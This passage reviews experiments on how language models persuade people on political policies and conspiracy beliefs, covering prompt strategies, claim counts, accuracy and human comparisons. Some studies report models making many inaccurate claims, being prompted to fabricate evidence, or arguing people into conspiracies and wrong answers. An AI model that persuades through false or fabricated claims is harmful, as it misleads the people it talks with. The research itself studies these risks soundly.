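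The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. The six models' average correlations ranged from −0.036 to 0.020. People disagreed about the comments, so no single ranking could have matched them all. But a model that gets the average opinion right is still little help for choosing between messages if it can't rank the comments.

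Models do much better when the contrast between arguments is obvious than when they have to predict which of two good arguments on the same side will persuade more people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) gave people and models machine-written reasons for or against possible answers to common-sense questions. Both rated an answer as more plausible when given reasons for it and less plausible when given reasons against it.

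Moore and colleagues show how a poor substitute for human readers could mislead a developer who trains a model to persuade. They created a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. An ordinary model playing the reader changed its belief more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one discussion of internet censorship, its belief rose from about 3 to 92 out of 100 after repetition, but stayed at 3 after GPT-5's arguments. A persuader trained on such a reader might learn to repeat itself.

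Moore and colleagues' alternative reader uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with rules for how a change in one affects the others. Its beliefs moved less in response to repetition than to GPT-5. Another model rated its behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants (81.3 against 80.0 out of 100), while the ordinary model scored 64.7. But these ratings again rely on a model as the judge. When the researchers compared the simulated readers with real people's final beliefs, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary model on a scale from 0 to 1.

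### No direct test of the three forms

A search of preprints found no experiment that measured readers' beliefs after a language model argued for the same claim by analogy, by generalisation and by cause. The search was limited, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

The studies of broader appeals can't replace it. In Chen's scheme, logos includes both statistics and causal reasoning, so arguments by generalisation and by cause get the same label. Ethos includes both expertise and personal experience, and a personal experience may or may not serve as an analogy.

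*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) presents a method for controlling the structure and order of a model's arguments. Researchers could use it to have a model write all three forms for each of many claims. The paper uses language models to judge the results, and acknowledges that this measures an argument's quality, not its effect on readers. It recommends experiments that measure people's beliefs before and after reading.

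## The 2025 experiments on eight persuasion strategies

The largest experiments on persuasion by language models compared whole strategies, each of which can contain several argument forms. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but 42,357 different people took part, because some joined more than one study.

Each participant received one of 707 political positions at random, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants used scales from 0 to 100 to say whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The average of the three answers, with the second reversed, mostly measures attitude to the policy, although the third question also measures a belief about its effects.

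Participants then talked with a model that was trying to increase their support, even if they already agreed. They could stop after two turns and had to stop after ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterward, participants answered the same questions again. Most of the control group talked with a model about something non-political, such as cats or iPhones. The effects are adjusted for participants' earlier answers.

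The 19 models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. Giving a model information about the participant added only 0.43 points to its effect. Using ten times more computing power in pre-training was associated with an extra 1.59 points. The effects of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which probably differed only in their post-training, were 3.5 points apart.

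### Conversation and a single message

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message raised support by 6.1 points, and its conversations raised support by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message raised support by 6.9 points, and its conversations raised support by 3.6 points more. Conversation was therefore about 50 per cent more persuasive than a message. The article gives 41 per cent for GPT-4o, but its figures imply 45 to 50. When the researchers contacted GPT-4o's participants again a month later, the two formats had about the same remaining effect.

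Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with smaller experiments, including those by Argyle and colleagues, in which a six-turn argument did no better than one message. Sample size alone does not explain the different results well, because Argyle's experiments were large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2 points. Argyle's experiments also differed in their participants, who were American, and in their model and topics.

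It's also unclear why conversation was more persuasive. A model can answer objections in a conversation, but it also writes about seven more messages, which leaves room for many more facts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a conversation with a message of the same length that makes the same claims.

### The eight prompts

The table shows how many points each of the eight strategies added to or subtracted from the effect of the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues did not classify the argument forms in the conversations, so the third column is an inference from the wording of the prompts.

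| Strategy | Instructions to the model | Argument forms it probably produced | Difference from basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give new facts, data, studies and expert opinions, and explain abstract ideas with analogies | Mostly generalisation, with some cause and expert evidence | +2.29 |
| Mega | Mix any of the other strategies | Any | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments, such as comparisons with other countries, appeals to history or authority, and costs and benefits | Analogy, cause and expert evidence | +1.26 |
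| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree, with local statistics if possible | Generalisation, but about people's opinions and not the policy's effects | +0.04 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can | Any | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell an emotional story about one person and weave in facts | Single cases, used as analogies or examples, with some cause | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the participant's moral values | Few of the three forms | −0.78 |
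| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and listen, then offer evidence or anecdotes | Any, but later in the conversation | −1.53 |

Each difference has a margin of error of about 0.45 points, so norms and storytelling were not detectably better or worse than the basic prompt. Compared with the control group, the information prompt raised support by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34, which makes the information prompt 27 per cent more persuasive. It beat the basic prompt in all three studies, by 1.4 to 2.8 points, although later experiments with other models have not always found this advantage.

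Moral reframing probably contains few of the three argument forms because those forms support predictions about a policy's effects, while an appeal to someone's values mostly supports the judgement that those effects are desirable. People may already accept that judgement.

Deep canvassing, which comes from door-to-door campaigning, delays the evidence. In the third study, it persuaded people less than the information prompt did, even though the GPT models sent more messages per conversation (about 7.7, compared with 6.5), so people did not simply leave before the evidence arrived. Argyle and colleagues tested a similar approach, the motivational interview, which also did poorly.

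These results don't show that listening or storytelling is a poor way for people to persuade each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such strategies may work less well for a machine, for example because people think it has less empathy. The storytelling prompt was also at a disadvantage because it told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, and a model would normally have to make that person up.

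To check that the models followed their prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o score 1,000 conversations for the presence of each strategy. In every group, the strategy in the prompt got the highest average score. No human readers checked these scores. A conversation could also score high on one strategy and still contain a good deal of another, which the storytelling prompt encouraged by asking for facts.

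### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the information prompt worked by making the models state more facts. They had GPT-4o list the checkable claims in every message from the persuading models, leaving out obvious or very widely known ones. It found 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. Another version of GPT-4o, with web search, then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100.

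Two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand for 198 messages. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's counts at 0.87, and the average of their accuracy scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. One fact-checker's counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.93 and the other's at 0.69. The two fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at 0.78, so GPT-4o agreed with them on counts about as well as they agreed with each other.

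The check is limited because all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, and because a correlation only shows that the two counts rise and fall together. A counter that found twice as many claims as a person in every message would still have a correlation of 1. Such a consistent difference matters little for comparing strategies, but "points per claim" depends on how finely the counter divides a text into claims.

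### Claims and persuasion

The next table shows the average number of claims per conversation in the third study, which used four of the most advanced models.

| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Difference in support from basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Mega | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
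| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.82 |

Strategies with more claims generally persuaded more. Across all the studies, the correlation between a strategy's average number of claims and its average effect was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. (In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) This correlation compares averages, as O'Keefe requires for conclusions about messages. But the interval ranges from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one because there were only eight strategies.

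In the third study, the simple correlation across the eight strategies is about 0.85. It is still about 0.77 when the information prompt is excluded, so that prompt does not account for the whole pattern.

The researchers also estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more support (interval 0.23 to 0.38). But they randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, so only the estimate of the strategy's effect is causal. The information prompt also asked for unfamiliar facts, named studies, expert opinion and a logical case, any of which could have increased support. The 0.30 would be the effect of adding a claim only if the prompts changed people's minds solely through the number of claims.

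Adding claims did not always increase support. In the third study, the norms strategy produced 7.6 more claims per conversation than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added about 2.3 points, but support was 0.9 points lower. The likely reason is that claims about who supports a policy give people little reason to think it would work. The information prompt's 17.5 extra claims should have added more than 5 points, but it gained only 2.8.

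In the second study's post-training, the model trained to predict belief change chose among open models' candidate replies. This raised the open models' effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else about the chosen replies.

The article also reports that claims explain 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions. A condition here is a combination of model, strategy, post-training and personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the average number of claims in each condition and tested how well that prediction accounted for people's final attitudes. They compared it with a baseline that ignored the condition and an upper bound that used everything about it. In effect:

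share explained = (R² with claims − R² of baseline) / (R² of upper bound − R² of baseline)

R² is the share of the variation in attitudes that a prediction accounts for. The 44 per cent is a share of the differences between conditions, which are much smaller than the differences between people. For models with their developers' own post-training, the figure was 75 per cent. R² has the same weakness as the slope, since a more capable model may both know more facts and argue better with them.

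Besides counting claims, the researchers measured information by asking participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Strategies with higher average ratings also persuaded more (correlation 0.90, interval 0.55 to 1.00). This suggests the result is not just a quirk of GPT-4o's counting. But participants gave the rating after reporting their final attitude, and people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they must have learned something.

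### Accuracy

GPT-4o fact-checked the claims and gave them an average accuracy score of 77 out of 100. The researchers counted any claim scoring above 50 as accurate, a generous threshold that 81 per cent of the claims met. Accuracy was lower in many of the most persuasive conditions. The table again covers the third study, and each pair of figures gives the result for the other seven prompts first, then the result for the information prompt.

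| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Effect on support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 / 10.9 | 90% / 84% | 8.5 / 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 / 27.8 | 78% / 62% | 11.8 / 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 / 22.3 | 82% / 72% | 10.5 / 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 / 35.3 | 73% / 45% | 9.0 / 11.8 |

The information prompt made all four models more persuasive and less accurate. Choosing the most promising of several replies also made open models more persuasive and less accurate, although it lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and other settings. These raised support by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They averaged 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims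 and 16 per cent across all conversations.

False claims might persuade people better than true ones because the truth can be inconvenient or dull. Or the falsehoods may be a side effect of making many claims, since a model that has to produce 30 facts in a few minutes may run out of ones it can state accurately. Grok-3's results fit the second explanation better. Under the information prompt, it made the most claims and got more than half of them wrong, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made far fewer claims. But the two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

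To test the question directly in the second study, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. The model was no more persuasive with this prompt than with the ordinary information prompt. Its estimated effect was 0.73 points lower, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28.

Permission to lie didn't make this model more persuasive, but this was a weak test of how persuasive lies are, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if each false claim had been much more persuasive than a true one, so small a change would have had little effect on the average persuasive effect.

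The researchers also compared conditions with the same total number of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the studies, and in the third they were less persuasive. In that study, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more support, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost no increase. Again, the researchers did not randomise accuracy, and a model that gets facts wrong may also argue badly in other respects, but both analyses favour the view that inaccuracy was a side effect of producing so many claims.

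An accurate claim can still be poor support for a conclusion. In Hoeken's experiment, the claim that Groningen's cultural centre made a profit within four years could have been true even if that centre was a poor comparison for Doetinchem's. The fact-checking model would then have given the claim a high score, because it scored each claim separately from the argument. The accuracy results therefore don't measure normative quality.

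### Argument forms in a fact-heavy conversation

The information prompt may have succeeded for reasons other than generalisation, the form that statistics usually support. It also asked for expert opinions and analogies and did not discourage causal explanations, so a single conversation could contain all of these forms. Each would add to the number of claims, and the experiment has only one result for the whole conversation.

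The number of claims is also a poor guide to an argument's form. Hoeken's generalisation covered 27 cultural centres, but someone counting claims might treat their average result as one claim. If a model described the centres one by one, it would make at least 27 claims without adding evidence. A causal argument could easily score low because a fact-checker can't look up the predictions among its steps, such as that people will come from nearby towns.

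The comparison between the information and storytelling prompts most resembles the older experiments on statistics and anecdotes. The information prompt did better by about 2.3 points, but in the third study it also produced three times as many claims, so the prompts differed in the amount of evidence as well as the kind. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of earlier research found a dependable advantage for more evidence but no established advantage for statistics over stories. The amount of evidence is therefore at least as good an explanation for the information prompt's success as the kind of evidence.

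The experiments also can't show whether any strategy persuaded people more than its perceived quality would predict. After the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed that their partner had "made strong arguments", which is close to the rating needed, but Hackenburg and colleagues do not report the answers by strategy. Their results therefore give the difference in persuasion (ΔB) between each pair of strategies, but not the difference in rated quality (ΔQ). Participants may have thought the information prompt's arguments were much stronger than the others, in which case its advantage would be expected.

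## Whether evidence or the number of claims persuades

The information prompt made models offer more evidence and make more claims, so the 2025 trial can't show which changed people's attitudes. Later studies have had models argue without facts, told newer models to supply more facts, and limited how much models can write. The results conflict, partly because removing all facts is a different test from adding more.

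### Taking the facts away

In 2025 Lin and colleagues published experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate in a real election. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 percentage points in samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The effect was much smaller in the United States, where a model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. According to Science in Poland, stopping the models from using facts reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland, which would leave about 2 of the 10 points in Poland.

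Research on conspiracy theories gave a similar result. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in them. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of these conversations with 1,297 people. The model still reduced belief when its replies were concise, when participants knew it aimed to change their minds, and when it gave them factual information without otherwise trying to persuade them. It had no detectable effect when it tried to persuade them without presenting counterevidence. Each version had only about 160 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

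In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object that banning facts may make a model perform worse in general. For example, a chatbot that can't answer a request for evidence may seem evasive. A ban also affects some forms of argument more than others. Generalisations and analogies usually need real cases, but a causal argument can keep some of its force by relying on what people already know about how things work.

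The conspiracy experiment partly answers this objection, since other restrictions on the model did not remove its effect. But asking for short replies interferes with an argument much less than banning evidence does. It would be fairer to ban something of similar importance, such as replying to the participant's own points, and check whether the effect falls as much.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that experiments may credit a message's content with effects that depend on how people see the chatbot. In transcripts from the 2024 study, some participants dismissed the model as naive or too ready to believe whatever it had been told. Random assignment spreads such attitudes evenly across groups, so they can't explain why results differ between people who were given facts and people who weren't,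 unless withholding facts changes how people see the chatbot.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no evidence that a model became less persuasive when researchers described it as an expert, implying that it was human, or made it sound more human. This supports facts as the explanation only indirectly, by making it less likely that the effect depended on how people perceived the model.

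Persuasive facts do not necessarily lead people to the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and found that the model could also persuade people to believe one.

### Adding facts to newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le made the opposite change in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. They gave some models a plain instruction to persuade and others the exact information prompt from the 2025 trial. The topics were raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and making immigrants living in the country illegally eligible for in-state college tuition. In August 2025 the models argued against the wage increase and for tuition eligibility. In November they argued against each participant's existing view.

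Participants answered on a five-point scale, but the main analysis counts only whether they ended up on the model's side. An effect of 0.20 therefore means the conversation added 20 percentage points to the share of people on that side.

| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 0.164 | 0.182 |
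| Grok 4 | August | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| Grok 4 | November | 0.104 | 0.137 |
| GPT-5 | November | 0.204 | 0.110 |

The information prompt made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive in both experiments, had mixed results with Gemini, and made both GPT models less persuasive. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Averaged across models, the two prompts were about equally persuasive. On immigration, for example, the information prompt's effect was 0.196 in August and 0.158 in November, versus 0.210 and 0.184 for the plain prompt. On the minimum wage, its effect was larger by less than 0.01 both times.

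That conclusion depends partly on reducing five answers to two, which ignores anyone who moved without changing sides. On the full scale, reported in the paper's appendix, the information prompt was ahead in all four comparisons, by between 0.003 and 0.062 points. The average lead was about 0.04 points, or roughly 1 per cent of the distance between the ends of the scale, compared with 2.3 per cent in the 2025 trial. So the two studies' results differ less on the average benefit than the main analysis suggests. They still differ on GPT, which did better with the plain prompt on the full scale too.

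The models may explain some of the difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer model a persuasion prompt and 60 political positions from the 2025 trial. It found 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the trial. If newer models already supply many facts when told only to persuade, an information prompt would add less. However, the study did not compare the models under controlled conditions, and its result can't explain why the information prompt made GPT-5 worse.

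Adding some evidence to an argument that has none may also help much more than adding further evidence. Lin's experiments compared facts with no facts, whereas Chen, Kalla and Le compared many facts with the number a model would offer anyway. A large loss from removing facts would then be compatible with a small gain from adding more.

### Ten strategies found in the conversations

To find out why some models did better, Chen, Kalla and Le identified strategies from the conversations instead of choosing a list beforehand. They formed five pairs of conditions, such as GPT with the plain prompt and GPT with the information prompt. For each pair, they gave GPT-5 mini ten conversations at a time and asked what might explain the difference in persuasiveness. They kept the explanations that recurred across batches and merged similar ones, which left ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated all 4,790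 conversations from 1 to 5 for each strategy.

A research assistant rated 100 of the conversations. These ratings correlated with the model's for every strategy, though less closely for some, including hedging.

The next table shows how much further people moved towards the model's position, on the five-point scale, for each extra point in a strategy's rating.

| Strategy | Example of what the model does | Difference in attitude change | 95% interval |
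|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | Suggests signing a petition | 0.379 | 0.337 to 0.421 |
| Explicit sources, evidence and numbers | Names a study or gives a figure | 0.007 | −0.013 to 0.026 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | Admits uncertainty or a cost | −0.117 | −0.152 to −0.082 |
| Argumentative framing | Rebuts the participant's position | −0.334 | −0.365 to −0.303 |

GPT-5 made unusually many calls to action with the plain prompt, which Chen, Kalla and Le suggest may be why it persuaded so well. They also suggest that the result for evidence helps explain why the information prompt gave no overall advantage.

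These figures don't show the effect of each strategy, because the researchers did not assign strategies at random. A model may suggest a petition because someone has already agreed with it, and offer rebuttals because someone keeps objecting. Suppose 40 of 100 people move one point early in a conversation and the other 60 never move. The model then suggests a petition to 30 of the 40 and to six of the 60. People who received the suggestion moved by an average of 30/36, or 0.83 points, and the others by 10/64, or 0.16. The suggestion therefore appears to add about 0.7 points, even though it came after everyone who moved had already done so.

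Chen, Kalla and Le got nearly identical results when they compared only conversations that used the same model and prompt. Differences between models are therefore unlikely to have produced the associations, but people talking with the same model can still differ in how receptive they are. Another weakness is that the researchers used GPT-5 mini to look for features that might explain the differences in persuasiveness, then tested those features on conversations from the same experiment. Testing them on new conversations would be fairer.

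The near-zero association for evidence is just as hard to interpret. If models cite more sources to sceptical people, who change their beliefs less, evidence could help persuade people and still show almost no association with belief change. The rating also measures how prominent sources and numbers are, not how many claims the model makes.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a later version of the conspiracy study, compared the number of claims in the model's first message with a score for the message's use of facts and evidence. The correlation was only 0.28 across all eight versions of the conversation, and −0.14 after adjusting for version. A model can make many claims without relying heavily on evidence, so a weak result for evidence ratings doesn't rule out an effect of the number of claims.

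### Limiting AI to human length and speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested the effect of the number of claims less directly, by comparing AI with people who write much less. In their first three studies, participants discussed one of ten British policies in a text chat, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models received the information prompt from the 2025 trial.

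The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 such workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Effect on attitude (points out of 100) |
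|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

AI persuaded people more than any of these groups did. In the first study, it beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points. Its messages averaged 294 words and took under a second to write, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

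Before the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw which of their conversations had worked, and could check what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 points (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it is unclear whether the coaching made them more persuasive.

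This is only weak evidence against the idea that claims persuade. In the 2025 trial, each claim was associated with 0.30 points of support, and at that rate 1.6 claims would add only about 0.5 points. The study could not have detected such a small gain.

Hackenburg and colleagues changed the AI much more, limiting some models to about the debaters' message length and typing speed. The limit reduced the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

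The researchers randomly assigned participants to the limited or unlimited AI, so the limit itself caused the loss. But the limit made messages both shorter and slower. Shorter messages leave less room for claims, explanations and replies to objections, and waiting a minute and a half could make a conversation tedious. Testing long, slow messages and short, fast ones would show whether length or delay mattered more.

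Participants also rated their partner on scales from 0 to 100. The limit lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how well they felt understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the larger drops, in argument strength and learning, as a sign that the limit mainly reduced the information people received.

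The limited AI scored 11.8 lower than the unlimited AI on rated quality (ΔQ = −11.8) and 4.2 lower on persuasion (ΔB = −4.2). The two differences went in the same direction, unlike in Hoeken's experiment with the causal argument. But the same people gave both answers, so their quality ratings may partly result from having been persuaded.

### How well the number of claims predicts persuasion

Across 13 conditions in the first two studies (each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI), the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The analysis measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so doubling from three to six counts as much as doubling from 15 to 30. This fits the idea that each additional piece of evidence adds less persuasive effect than the one before.

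Hackenburg and colleagues found that the human groups that made more claims also persuaded more, again with an R² of 0.89. By contrast, Jillian Fisher, an AI and society expert at the University of Washington quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, had called it an open question why facts make chatbots but not humans more persuasive. The first two studies had only four human groups, however, and four unrelated points would fit a line that closely about 6 per cent of the time.

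When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage over people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the analysis included both. However, the coached debaters' gain of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, implies that they made between four and five per conversation. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, though it should have been if only the number of claims mattered. The debaters may have chosen better claims or explained them better.

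The total amount of information in a conversation seems to matter more than the number of claims per word. If the limited and unlimited conversations had about the same number of messages, the limited AI made roughly 70 per cent more claims per word, because it cut its length more than its claims, but it was still less persuasive.

### Claims that are false

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion whether or not the claims are accurate. The number of all claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). With only 13 conditions, this difference is weak evidence for their suggestion. A persuader who makes many claims will usually make many accurate ones too, so the effects of the two counts are hard to separate.

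They also found, more directly, that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' belief that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally closely associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally closely associated with persuasion.

This last result conflicts with the third study of the 2025 trial, where accurate claims were associated with an increase in support and inaccurate claims with almost no increase. Neither project randomly assigned true and false claims, so neither result settles how accuracy affects persuasion. There is stronger evidence that participants failed to notice false claims than there is for exactly how much those claims affected persuasion.

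People react to falsehoods they recognise. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz for money while a partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. People working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Their score rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right answers and fell to 55.1 per cent when it argued for wrong ones. False arguments changed the score about as much as true ones.

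But Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. Some participants remained at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer after Claude had argued against it, and they afterwards followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Someone who knows the answer to a quiz question can catch a false claim immediately, but few people can do the same with an unfamiliar statistic about housing or immigration.

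### Confident language

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude may have persuaded people because it sounded confident. People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding. Claude used more "maximizers", such as "completely" and "totally". It also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", and fewer milder intensifiers, such as "deeply", but neither of these two differences helped to explain its lead.

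The researchers estimated the part of the lead associated with maximizers by multiplying two figures:

indirect effect = (Claude's extra use of maximizers) × (increase in compliance per unit of use)

= 0.15 × 10.40 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The published figure, which uses unrounded numbers, is 1.53 points, about a fifth of Claude's 7.6-point lead. In a model with all the language measures together, maximizers still accounted for 1.41 points. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.84 points, but its interval ran from −1.42 to 10.89. The contribution of confidence was therefore easier to estimate, but the quiz doesn't show that it mattered more than the number of words.

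Liu and colleagues warn that they counted words without considering context, and that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of Claude's writing. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude but was not clearly more persuasive than people overall.

In the policy conversations, AI used fewer maximizers than humans did and still persuaded more. Controlling for maximizers, hedges and other intensifiers did not reduce its lead. Wu and colleagues varied the tone of AI responses and found that neutral responses changed beliefs the most on average, more than very confident ones did. Confident language may help when people have to guess a quiz answer, but it is a poor explanation for AI's success in policy arguments.

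### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for the association between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

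Diminishing returns are compatible with all three. Suppose each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being the one that convinces a given reader, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about 14 per cent for three claims, 46 per cent for 12 and 85 per cent for 37. Doubling the list from 37 to 74 would raise it only to 98 per cent. The curve would look similar if the claims' effects added up but later claims repeated earlier points, or if readers took the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case but found 30 hardly more impressive than 20.

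If one well-chosen claim is enough, a model given more information about its reader should be much more persuasive. In the 2025 trial, giving models information about participants increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but knowing a person's age or politics may not help much in predicting which argument would change their mind.

The evidence on accuracy fits the idea that people respond to the sheer number of claims. The norms prompt in the 2025 trial counts against this idea, because it added many claims without making models more persuasive. Persuasion that depends on the number of claims should also fade quickly, but AI's effect did not fade proportionally faster than that of human persuaders.

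On present evidence, the most likely explanation is that each additional relevant claim persuades people further, but by less than the one before. A claim can persuade people who haven't checked it, as long as they accept it and see that it bears on the policy. But no experiment has varied the number of claims while keeping the length, pace and quality of the writing constant.

Such an experiment could use a pool of 20 relevant claims for each of several policies. Participants would first name their main concern about a policy, then read one of four texts of equal length. Texts with fewer claims would need neutral background to make up the length.

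| Text | Result if claims add up | Result if one claim has to fit | Result if the number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four relevant claims chosen at random | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| All 20 relevant claims | More persuasive | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Four relevant claims that address the reader's concern | About the same as baseline | About as persuasive as all 20 | About the same as baseline |
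| Four random relevant claims and 16 checkable facts that don't support the policy | About the same as baseline | About the same as baseline | About as persuasive as all 20 |

The explanations could all be partly right, in which case the effects of the third and fourth texts would both fall between those of the texts with four and 20 claims. Irrelevant facts might also distract readers from the good claims, so a poor result for the fourth text would not completely rule out that the number of claims acts as a cue.

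On the earlier illustrative figures, detecting a 2-point difference with these four texts and a control group would take about 4,400 people, if the researchers measured attitudes beforehand. A larger trial could also compare generalisations, analogies and causal explanations while holding the number of claims constant. To do this, the researchers could include equal numbers of each form in the pool and randomise which forms appeared in the four-claim texts.

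## Stories, emotion and calls to act: lasting effects and behaviour

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes within minutes of a conversation. A campaign for a new law needs people to still support the law weeks later, and may also need them to sign a petition or give money. The strategy that changes attitudes most at first won't necessarily produce the most lasting support or the most action.

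### Four ways to argue for selling kidneys

In the master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing* (University of Waterloo), Sheen (2025) followed people for 18 weeks after a short chat in which GPT-3.5 argued that buying and selling kidneys should be legal. The model used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (appealing to the overall good), deontological (appealing to moral principles such as personal liberty), emotional or narrative. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own views instead.

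The participants were Americans recruited online, with 632 at the start, 499 after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after 18 weeks. Each time, they rated their attitude from 1 to 9. The table shows how far each group had moved from its starting point, in standard deviations of people's changes.

| Argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
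| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

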